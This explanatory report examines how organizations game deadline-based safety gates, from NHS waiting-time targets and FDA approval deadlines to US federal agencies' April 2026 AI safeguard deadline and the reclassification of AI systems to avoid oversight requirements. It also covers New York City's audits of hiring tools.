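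*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) cites official figures in which the share of patients who spent more than four hours in the emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004, even though more patients were coming. Officially, hospitals dealt with 96% of patients within four hours in 2004/05, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had been dealt with in that time.

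Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring them. Others left patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. A separate target required hospitals to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours of admission, and some met it by putting the trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

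Ambulance services had their own target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" their response times to bring them under the limit. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening also varied between services, from fewer than 10% to more than 50%. Differences between patients can hardly explain such a range. It shows how much freedom organizations have when they apply a loosely defined category, though it doesn't prove that anyone changed a label to meet the target.

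The worst harm in Bevan and Hood's account came from a target for new eye patients. One hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

Nobody audited the waiting-time data systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real. They did report that in March 2003 almost no patient in England had waited more than 12 months for a planned operation, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Governments there did not publish ratings or punish managers in the same way. The writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted by LSE, later concluded that the English approach had worked and that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily".

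In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) asked whether the four-hour target made patients healthier. They had no data from before the target and no English hospitals without one, so they used a method called bunching. A graph of waiting times has a large spike just before four hours. They assumed that the target did not affect patients who left within three hours or after 400 minutes, and used the shape of the graph in those ranges to estimate waiting times in the middle range without a target. They then compared the outcomes of patients in the middle range with the outcomes they would have expected without the target.

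The target cut waits for those patients by an average of 21 minutes. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted about 12% more patients. The extra admissions involved little additional treatment, so Gruber and colleagues regard them largely as "placeholders" that let hospitals meet the target. They helped to raise total costs by about 5%. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14%, or about four for every thousand patients affected. After a year the reduction was 3%. Gruber and colleagues estimate the cost at $43,000 per year of life saved, if the benefit lasted only one year.

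The result assumes that the patients doctors hurried through were similar to those who still waited too long. The two groups were alike in age and in how many had come by ambulance. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimated benefit too small. Gruber and colleagues also found that the fall in deaths varied with how ill patients were, which affected how much the target shortened their waits, but not with how crowded the wards were, which affected how many extra patients doctors admitted. This suggests that the shorter waits saved lives and the placeholder admissions did not.

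Results elsewhere are mixed. Open Forum reports that a similar rule in Australia reduced overcrowding, but that researchers could not settle whether it reduced deaths. New Zealand chose a looser six-hour target. According to the Health Research Council of New Zealand, hospitals there improved their procedures and invested in new facilities, and admission rates barely changed. When NHS England planned to abolish its target, Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, argued against the plan because waits well beyond four hours increase deaths among admitted patients.

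Gaming at an AI gate therefore does not prove that the gate has failed. English hospitals gamed their waiting-time target, yet the target probably saved lives. Waiting is itself dangerous to some patients, so even a manager who cared only about meeting the target did some good by shortening the wait. Submitting an AI impact assessment on time does not help patients unless somebody acts on it. An error-rate target is closer to the English case, because reducing errors can help patients directly.

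Bunching just under a limit could also help authorities detect gaming. Suppose that two hundred hospitals test their triage tools against a maximum gap of 3 percentage points. If forty report gaps between 2.5 and 3 points and only two report gaps between 3 and 3.5, some of the forty probably chose their test patients to get under the limit. An authority couldn't see this from one hospital's report, so it would have to collect all the results, including the failures.

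### When the reviewer is in a hurry

A deadline can also affect the people who judge whether a product is safe. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies and in return has committed to deciding most applications within a set time. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before these deadlines were more likely to prove unsafe.

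The FDA disputed their data. CTV News reported that its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, also said the agency would not approve a drug if it was not ready and could always refuse. Carpenter later acknowledged mistakes that the FDA had pointed out, but said the agency's own records contained errors too. The corrected figures are in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Between 1993 and 2005 the FDA approved 88 drugs near a deadline, and 15% of them later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of other drugs. The 15% is about 13 drugs, so a few errors in the records could change it noticeably.

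Woodcock's reply doesn't explain the pattern, because reviewers who are free to refuse may still feel pressure to approve. A better alternative explanation is that difficult applications take longer, so riskier drugs are more likely to reach the deadline. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that these approvals had more safety problems, but this was largely the same line of research. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) provides more independent evidence. It found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that drugs approved in these surges have more adverse effects, including deaths. There is no particular reason for difficult applications to finish in December, so haste is the more likely cause. None of these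 studies counts the patients who benefited from getting a good drug sooner.

These deadlines applied to the FDA as the regulator, not to the drug companies, so the finding is weak evidence of how a deployer behaves. It applies to the hospital's safety committee, which might receive a retrained triage tool in mid-April and have to decide by the end of the month. The same pressure could affect a European authority that has ordered a correction within fifteen working days and then has to judge it. If the tool stays off until the committee is satisfied, a slow review is expensive and inconvenient but does not put an unproven tool back into use. The committee will still feel pressure to approve the tool. The FDA's reviewers apparently felt that pressure too, even though a drug also stays off the market until they decide.

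### The railway deadline that Congress moved

In 2008, after a train collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, the US Congress ordered railways to install positive train control by 31 December 2015. This system automatically slows or stops a train if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. By 2015, it was clear that most railways would miss the deadline. Several warned that they would stop carrying passengers and some hazardous chemicals in the new year, because running trains without the system would be illegal.

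In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railways that had met certain conditions by then, such as installing all the necessary equipment. Most needed the extra time. In December 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration announced that the system was operating on all of the roughly 57,500 miles of track where the law required it.

In December 2017, a passenger train took a 30 mph curve near DuPont, Washington, at about 80 mph and derailed, killing three people. Positive train control would have prevented the accident, but because of the delay it was not yet operating on that line.

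The railways were partly unwilling to comply and partly unable, since they needed radio frequencies and equipment that worked across different companies' trains. But they also knew that Congress was unlikely to allow the original consequence of missing the deadline, because it would have hurt the public so badly. A hospital that has cut its triage nurses has similar bargaining power. The second extension was better designed than the first, because a railway had to show physical progress to qualify. An AI deployer could show completed tests or a contract with a new vendor, but it has nothing as easy to count as miles of track, and a model that is 90% retrained may be no safer than it was at the start.

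### Higher penalties for repeat offenders

US air pollution rules use escalating penalties instead of a single large one. The Environmental Protection Agency treats a factory's first violations fairly lightly. If a factory commits serious violations or fails to correct them, the agency can designate it a high-priority violator, which brings closer scrutiny and larger fines until it resolves its violations. A factory that invests in cleaner equipment early can avoid the added scrutiny and fines.

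Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer estimated the value of this approach in *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020). They built a model of how factories decide when to invest in pollution controls, fitted it to enforcement records, and simulated a system that ignored a factory's history. With total fines held constant, the damage from pollution rose by 164%. That figure relies on factories weighing future penalties roughly as the model assumes. The reasoning behind escalation is that the prospect of the heaviest fines makes an early repair worthwhile, even though most factories never pay them.

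Escalation can't make up for a lack of inspection. With a 10% chance of being caught, the hospital in the earlier calculation would face an expected cost of $0.6m for an unsound downgrade. If being caught also led to years of closer scrutiny, costing it another $10m, the expected cost would rise to $1.6m, which is still less than the cost of withdrawing the tool.

Authorities would also have to decide whether to keep records by product or by organization. A vendor could escape a product's record by renaming the tool, so an organization's record would be harder to escape. But a hospital that tests its AI tools every month will find more failures than one that tests them once a year, so an authority that escalates after every reported failure would punish the more careful hospital. It could instead count only the failures that a hospital hid or left uncorrected after the deadline.

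## What did US federal agencies do when their April 2026 deadline arrived?

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for their most consequential AI systems or stop using them. Like CISA's order on software flaws, the deadline carried no fines. Each agency was responsible for shutting down its own systems if they lacked the safeguards. A few agencies reported that they had finished, others had done part of the work, and five large departments published nothing and did not answer a reporter's questions.

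### The seven minimum practices

The deadline comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memorandum known as M-25-21. OMB, the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management, issued it on 3 April 2025 and gave agencies 365 days to put safeguards in place for high-impact AI. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, even if a person reviews that output. OMB presumes that fifteen kinds of use are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and detecting fraud in government services. An official who decides that one of these uses isn't high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

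For each high-impact system, the agency must carry out seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks. An agency that can't see the vendor's code or data can query the system and study the outputs.
2. Complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
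3. Monitor the system in use for harmful effects and changes in performance.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits harm.
6. Offer people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

None of the seven sets a maximum error rate. A federal hospital using the triage tool from the earlier example would have to test it, but could then record the 7-point gap between language groups, describe some mitigation, accept the risk in writing and keep the tool running. OMB requires agencies to stop using AI whose risks they cannot properly mitigate, but each agency decides what proper mitigation is.

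An agency must "safely discontinue" any high-impact system that does not comply, with two exceptions. The first is a pilot of limited scale and duration that the chief AI officer has certified. People must be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

The second exception is a waiver, a recorded decision to exempt a particular system from a named requirement. Only the chief AI officer can grant one, after a written risk assessment, and only if meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary. Being behind schedule does not qualify, although an agency could argue that a shutdown would halt critical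 work.

### The first deadline and its 206 extensions

Agencies had already faced a similar deadline. In March 2024, under President Biden, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, or M-24-10, required them to apply minimum practices to "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI by 1 December 2024 or stop using it. An agency could ask OMB for a non-renewable extension of up to one year for a particular system. It had to apply before 15 October, explain why it could not meet the deadline, describe how it would limit the risks in the meantime, and provide a plan for complying.

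By 16 December 2024, agencies had reported 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses, and 206 of them (91%) had received an extension, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. The council did not report how many extensions agencies requested, so the number that OMB refused is unknown. More than 100 organizations had urged OMB to refuse the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) an extension and make it stop using its non-compliant systems, according to EPIC (2024), a privacy group that joined the appeal.

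Agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluations, mitigation of emerging risks, and impact assessments. OMB considered whether refusing them more time would interrupt critical government services. When nine in ten of the covered systems aren't ready, the authority can hardly insist on switching them all off, a difficulty Congress also had with the railways.

The 91% figure is also uncertain because agencies kept adding systems to the list. OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) lists 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses reported by 23 January 2025. If none of the late additions had an extension, the share with extensions was 59%.

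The longest extensions would have expired in December 2025. Before then, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, whose April 2026 deadline gave the same agencies another four months despite the ban on renewals. The new memorandum dropped some practices, such as notifying people when AI contributed to a decision against them, but kept most of the others, so agencies had two years to prepare by April 2026.

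M-25-21 has no procedure for extensions. In 2024 an agency that was running late could get more time by submitting a plan and protecting people in the meantime. In 2026 it could pause the system, seek a waiver, change its classification or miss the deadline. Removing extensions made the rule formally stricter, but late agencies no longer had to explain the delay to OMB.

### What agencies reported in April

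Agencies publish their uses of AI in annual inventories, which OMB combines. The 2025 edition contains 3,611 uses at 41 agencies, 445 of them high-impact, according to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an online register of the data. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had more of the high-impact uses than any other agency, according to FedScoop's news article *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many of these systems did not need to meet the April deadline, because the inventory also includes planned, pilot and retired systems.

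Shortly after the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes fifteen of them by name:

| Position in April 2026 | Agency | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Reported completion | Veterans Affairs | Filled in the required fields for 90 deployed systems |
| | Labor | Had one high-impact use, and had paused or ended any that did not comply |
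| Reported completion, but with gaps in the inventory | NASA | Had not finished the independent review or monitoring plans for its one high-impact use |
| Partly done | State | Listed no appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses |
| | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Relabelled systems and used a waiver | Energy | Downgraded both of its deployed high-impact uses, and waived one practice for another system |
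| Published no risk levels | General Services Administration | Said it had not had to end any use for non-compliance |
| Reported no high-impact uses | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Had nothing to complete |
| Published no update and did not reply | Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Homeland Security updated its inventory in July |

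The Department of Veterans Affairs is the main example of an agency that finished a large amount of work. Its systems include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment, and filled in all nine compliance fields for the 90 that stayed in use. The EPA had only one deployed high-impact system and did not finish, so the amount of work doesn't explain which agencies were late.

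VA had also received most of the 2024 extensions. FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024) reports that VA had 145 of the 227 uses that agencies had flagged by then. Only 21 of the 227 had no extension, so at least 124 of VA's uses had one. VA needed more time for most of its systems in 2024 and reported them complete in 2026, which suggests that extra time can help an agency that is working on the problem. However, a completed field shows only that VA described a safeguard, not that the safeguard works.

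Waivers were rare. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found that none of the roughly 20 compliance plans agencies had published by the autumn of 2025 confirmed an approved waiver, although most described a process for granting one. The Department of Energy waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it had labelled the tool not high-impact, so the tool did not need a waiver.

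An agency has little reason to use a waiver, because a senior official must state in writing that the agency will leave out a safeguard and then defend that decision every year. Missing the deadline requires no signature. The more honest choice therefore draws more attention, as it does for the hospital department that would rather downgrade its tool than ask for ninety more days.

### The limits of the inventories

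Each agency writes its own inventory entries, and nobody outside routinely checks them against the systems. The inventories also exclude individual uses at the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Changes in reporting can look like changes in behaviour. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425 in a year, which the agency attributed mainly to including research projects it had previously left out, according to FedScoop.

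How an agency classifies its AI uses also affects what outsiders can see. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies certify certain common commercial products without listing each use, but required an individual entry for every high-impact use. If an agency wrongly decides that a use of such a product is not high-impact, that use may have no individual entry.

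On 15 April 2026, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reported that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards. This figure probably describes the inventories before agencies revised them for the deadline, so it is evidence of how much remained to be done shortly beforehand, not of how many agencies missed the date. It cannot include VA's updated entries unless Brookings judged them incomplete. Those entries included 90 complete systems, which would be less than 15% of the total only if agencies had more than 600 deployed high-impact systems. Agencies had reported only 445 high-impact uses of any kind.

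A missing update does not prove that an agency skipped the work. M-25-21 required agencies to document the seven practices by 3 April and be ready to report them to OMB. The Justice Department could have had complete files that it did not publish, or it could have done very little. Only OMB could find out, by asking for the documents.

### Shutdowns, staffing and other explanations

A 43-day government shutdown interrupted work in the autumn of 2025. OMB moved the deadline for publishing the annual inventories from 2 December to 28 January but did not move the April deadline. DHS then lost more time to a partial shutdown that had lasted over 50 days when FedScoop inquired. Even if all compliance work stopped during both shutdowns, DHS lost only about an eighth of the time since March 2024. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that a shutdown did not excuse the delay because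 "people knew this deadline was coming up."

Some agencies missed the deadline for their compliance plans, which was 30 September 2025, the day before the first shutdown began. When FedScoop looked for the plans, nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies had published neither a plan nor the AI strategy that M-25-21 also required. Two of the nine, NASA and Justice, mentioned the shutdown in their replies. The shutdown could have delayed documents that were nearly ready, but it doesn't explain why they weren't ready by the due date.

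Staff shortages are a better explanation for the delayed safeguards, though the evidence is indirect. According to Brookings, agencies posted 318 technical job listings that asked for AI skills in 2024. From the start of 2025 until its report in April 2026, they posted only 160 for full-time roles that required AI expertise. The Trump administration was also cutting the federal workforce, and many recently hired AI specialists were easier to dismiss because they were still on probation. Brookings could not establish how many left. In their 2025 plans, agencies cited a lack of AI skills, poor data and old IT systems as obstacles to using AI, some in almost the same words as the year before. The plans covered AI use in general, so they don't show that these problems delayed the safeguards.

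Staff shortages could also undermine compliance after the deadline. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He proposed instead giving AI agents minimal privileges and monitoring them continuously. Rojas was speaking about AI tools broadly, not about high-impact systems. But human oversight is one of the seven practices, and an agency with enough reviewers in April may not have enough a year later.

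An agency that is late because of staff cuts is unable rather than unwilling to comply, but the government that set the deadline also made the cuts. Similarly, the hospital bought its triage tool without paying for anyone to test it. The five silent departments are also among the largest in the government, so they should have been better able than most to move people onto the work.

The agencies' replies are weak evidence of which ones were trying to comply. The EPA told FedScoop that its offices were still confirming the status of their systems and applying the necessary oversight, which is consistent with a late but genuine effort. The other departments did not reply, which could mean anything from a busy press office to a decision that the deadline did not matter.

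### Consequences for missing the date

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that OMB had penalized an agency for missing the deadline or ordered one to switch off a system. M-25-21 entitles OMB to ask for documents but sets no penalty for failing to produce them. OMB also influences agencies' budgets and may have pressed some agencies privately.

Courts are unlikely to enforce the deadline. M-25-21 does not create rights for the public, so a person harmed by a non-compliant system would probably have to sue under another law. No court appears to have ruled on a missed April deadline.

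Auditors and Congress have put the most visible pressure on the Small Business Administration (SBA), which published its first AI inventory only in March 2026. The SBA kept an internal list in 2024 but did not publish it, citing missing documentation and staff turnover, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the SBA had not consistently met its reporting requirements. Later that month a House committee advanced a bill that would make the SBA report on its AI use every year.

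In September, the SBA's inspector general found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened the AI governance board that M-25-21 required by July 2025, according to Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. The agency's April report of no high-impact uses is therefore weak evidence that it had none. The inspector general believed that a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, which was missing from the inventory, was high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying such uses. The inspector general will close them when the agency provides evidence that it has carried them out.

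Auditing is slower than a shutdown and carries no direct penalty, but the auditors found things that the inventory did not show. An inspector general's staff talked to managers and found a system that the SBA had not listed. An authority that only collected forms would have recorded the SBA as having nothing to fix.

### Homeland Security after the deadline

DHS has drawn more criticism than any other agency, partly because of what its systems do. Mobile Fortify, for example, lets officers photograph a person and check the face against a database. Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reported that the department's inspector general had called for better governance of its AI in an audit published before M-25-21.

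The department posted its updated inventory in mid-July 2026, more than three months late. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop (2026) that the department deserved credit for revisiting the inventory at all, though some of the changes raised new questions.

Reviewers disagree about how well DHS has met its transparency duties. In February, the GAO found that the January version of DHS's AI inventory contained the required information, according to *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (EconoTimes, 2026). In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that DHS and its immigration enforcement agency had failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards. The GAO assessed whether the required information was there,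 which is a much easier test than whether the public can judge the risks from it.

A DHS directive that took effect in September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, called the provision "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through." Bowman objected that the waivers need no independent review or public notice and have no expiry date.

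The directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so on a plain reading, a waiver of one of the seven minimum practices would still have to meet one of OMB's two grounds, be reported to OMB and be certified every year. The new power matters more for restrictions in DHS's own directive, such as its ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance. Levinson-Waldman expects a capable chief AI officer could write a justification for almost any waiver, and it would then be up to OMB to object.

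## How do deployers reclassify a system so that the requirement no longer applies?

A deployer can reclassify a system without changing it by describing its role in a decision differently. The hospital in the earlier example could relabel its triage scores "advisory" and tell the safety committee that nurses decide who sees a doctor first. If the committee accepts this, the gate no longer covers the tool and the 30 April deadline lapses. US agencies, New York employers and companies that sell AI in Europe can all make similar arguments, and each is the first to classify its own system even though it would benefit from the lighter label.

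### Whether the output is "a principal basis"

In the US government, most arguments for reclassifying a system concern whether its output is "a principal basis" for a decision, as the definition of high-impact AI requires. An agency can argue that a person makes the decision, or that the system only extracts information for people to use.

Before the current rules existed, agencies were already arguing that a requirement did not apply because a person reviewed the system's output. US Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), has a system that detects people on the border and distinguishes them from animals and vehicles. According to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, DHS decided under the 2024 rules that this system did not affect anyone's rights, because an agent reviews its output before acting. The article objects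 that the system's purpose is to start a chain of events that ends with agents finding and detaining people. It adds that people tend to defer to automated outputs, which makes the agent's review a weaker safeguard than it appears.

OMB gives human review less weight than DHS did, since M-25-21 covers AI even where a person oversees the decision. Just Security points out that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor, not the main one. A visa officer might rely equally on an interview, the applicant's papers and a software risk score, and each could be a principal basis. But OMB did not set a threshold for how important a factor must be, so an official who wants a less strict classification has wide latitude to argue that the AI's output is not important enough to qualify.

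Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of a decision-making process at all. A rule based on that question would be harder to avoid but would also cover many systems with little influence on the result.

A system can avoid the high-impact label even if its use is on OMB's list of fifteen presumed high-impact uses. Brookings describes the 2024 rule as requiring agencies to flag systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. Under M-25-21, the presumption covers a listed use only where the AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. If an official finds that it does not, the system falls outside both the presumption and the definition of high-impact AI.

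A deployer could measure how much a system influences decisions. Suppose the hospital gives the records of 500 past patients to two equally skilled groups of nurses. The nurses who can't see the tool's score agree with it on 400 patients, and the nurses who can see it agree on 480. The score has changed the decision for at least 80 patients, or 16%, so the hospital could hardly call the tool advisory. None of the agency explanations that FedScoop quotes includes a measurement like this.

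### The "presumed but not" label

The 2025 federal inventory has a separate label for systems that an agency presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 110 such systems and 445 high-impact ones. FedScoop also reports 110, but both took the number from OMB's consolidated data, so the match confirms the count but not whether the agencies' determinations were right.

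In January 2026, DHS applied the label to 46 of its active systems, almost as many as the 51 it called high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. One of the 46 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts information from criminal records and warrants for deportation officers. DHS reasoned that ELITE's outputs are "limited to normalized address data" (addresses in a standard format) and are not a principal basis for any decision. But officers looking for someone need an address, and a wrong one could send them to another family's home.

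Some of the 110 systems may never have had a heavier label, so the count may include systems that were not downgraded. Brookings has better evidence of changes because it matched more than 1,000 systems across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies had labelled 207 of these rights- or safety-impacting in 2024. They kept 175 in the new high-impact category and downgraded 32, or 15%, including nine law enforcement systems at the Justice Department. In more than half of the cases, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Only eight systems moved the other way, including tools for health care billing and diagnosis.

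Brookings matched systems by agency and name, so it would have missed any that an agency renamed. Of the 351 rights- or safety-impacting systems that agencies reported in 2024, 144 were outside the comparison. Agencies will have retired some of those, and may have renamed others and removed the label.

A downgrade also reduces what the public can see. OMB requires agencies to answer the inventory's questions about testing, impact assessments and appeals only for deployed systems that they have labelled high-impact. M-25-21 does require agencies to publish a summary of each determination and its justification, as far as the law allows. Outsiders must then rely mainly on that justification, which may be only a sentence or two long.

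### The tool for separated families

The best-documented downgrade is at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). When Customs and Border Protection separates a child from a parent, the *Ms. L. v. ICE* settlement requires it to send certain information about the parent to HHS's Office of Refugee Resettlement, which cares for the child. The information arrives as free text, and required details are sometimes missing. The office used to track this information by hand, inconsistently.

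HHS described its planned solution in a 2024 inventory entry, *Structuring and Validating Completeness of Case Data Information*. Commercial language models running on Palantir's software would extract the required details from the text and flag any that were missing. Staff would do a final review and ask CBP for the missing details. The resulting data would "assist in the placement process," in which the office decides where a child should live. HHS labelled the tool safety-impacting.

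In the 2025 inventory, HHS listed the tool as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Its reason was that the tool is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices" and that its outputs are not a principal basis for a significant decision, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the margin for error is "extremely low" when a tool affects children separated from their parents. He questioned whether HHS was reading the definition faithfully or using it to avoid safeguards, and complained that the justification was only two sentences long. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said agencies don't publish their full analyses, so outsiders can't check them. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions.

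HHS has a reasonable argument. A tool that copies a parent's name into a database field does not choose where a child lives, and staff can compare the field with the original text. But a check for missing details might not catch incorrect details. If the model enters the wrong reason for a separation, the record still looks complete, and a busy reviewer might pass it to the people making the placement.

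The stated reason also doesn't explain why the label changed. In 2024 HHS already knew that the tool would extract data and that staff would review the results, and the definition of safety-impacting AI already contained the words "a principal basis." Either the first label was too cautious or the second is too lenient. HHS could have said that it had corrected a mistake, and it may have scaled the tool back during development, but neither point is in the explanation that FedScoop quotes.

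When HHS issued its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), six months before the deadline, it still expected to develop "clear metrics" for identifying high-impact uses later. The plan offered a waiver, a pause or a complete halt for high-impact systems, but none of these is needed if an official finds that a system isn't high-impact.

A second tool at the same office may have changed in function as well as in label. The office receives hundreds of forms a day reporting concerns about children it has released, and it has a backlog. In 2024, HHS described a safety-impacting tool that would review the forms and recommend which to handle first. The 2025 inventory lists a very similar tool under a new name, also determined not to be high-impact, with no mention of prioritizing. FedScoop could not establish whether the two entries describe the same tool. If they do, and HHS removed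 the prioritizing function, the lighter label is easier to defend because the tool no longer influences which child gets attention first, but if HHS changed only the description, the children face the same risk as before.

In 2024, HHS labelled four systems rights- or safety-impacting, but the 2025 inventory lists none of them as high-impact. Two of the four, which were still in development, help review applications for nursing scholarships. One would make a "first cut at scoring" applicants' essays, yet HHS did not list it even as presumed high-impact. HHS classifies only two of its nearly 450 systems as high-impact, compared with 59% at Veterans Affairs. Some of that difference is expected, since Veterans Affairs runs a large hospital system and much of HHS's work is research, regulation and payment. The disappearance of all four earlier labels is harder to explain.

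### Changes around the April deadline

Several other agencies reclassified AI systems around the time the safeguards fell due. In April 2026, the Department of Energy downgraded two Microsoft products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact: Copilot for Microsoft 365, an office assistant, and Copilot Studio, which lets staff build their own AI agents. The department did not reply when FedScoop asked about them. An assistant that drafts emails probably never belonged in the high-impact category. The case for downgrading Copilot Studio is less clear, because the risk depends on what staff build with it.

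The Environmental Protection Agency downgraded a records management system the same month, but it kept the high-impact label on another deployed system that had not met all the requirements. This is some evidence that the agency was not trying only to look compliant, because it would then have had more reason to relabel the second system.

In the inventory DHS posted in July, CBP downgraded a tool called Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity without giving a reason and erased its earlier answers about safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called this perhaps the most troubling entry, because CBP had done the work and then "deleted the evidence of it." The downgrade saved CBP little initial paperwork, but it ended the agency's duty under M-25-21 to provide the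 continuing monitoring, training and human oversight that high-impact systems need.

DHS downgraded its use of the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers consult when screening visa applications. Its stated reason was that the tool is an advanced search function whose outputs are not a principal basis for any decision. But the tool also uses facial recognition to detect fraud, and a suspected match could plausibly decide an application. Bowman considered a written justification, whatever its quality, the minimum for any downgrade.

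The Transportation Security Administration reclassified one DHS system, a screening tool called Answer Engine, as high-impact and supplied information about its safeguards. Bowman said this showed that reclassification "can work." But DHS marked the required appeal process as not applicable, and Bowman objected that the tool could contribute to someone being detained or prevented from travelling.

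### Hiring tools in New York City

Private employers in New York City can reclassify a tool so that the city's audit requirement no longer applies, without filing anything. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for race and gender bias within the past year. The employer must publish the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio," which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The city sets no minimum ratio, so the safety gate is having the audit done.

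The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the city defines narrowly. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached by other means. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a work sample 30% each, needs an audit. If it reduces the score's weight to 33% and raises the interview's to 34%, it can argue that it no longer needs one, although the score has almost as much influence as before.

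Nobody has to approve an employer's judgment about whether it is covered. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this discretion "unfettered" and cites a count of only nineteen published audits in the first six months.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used the tools it regulates, and others may have decided that it didn't cover theirs. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell these employers from the ones that ignored the law.

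Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, but the researchers suggest that employers' discretion might also explain the pattern. An employer with a bad result can decide that the law doesn't cover its tool and publish nothing. If employers did this, the published audits would come mostly from those whose tools had done well.

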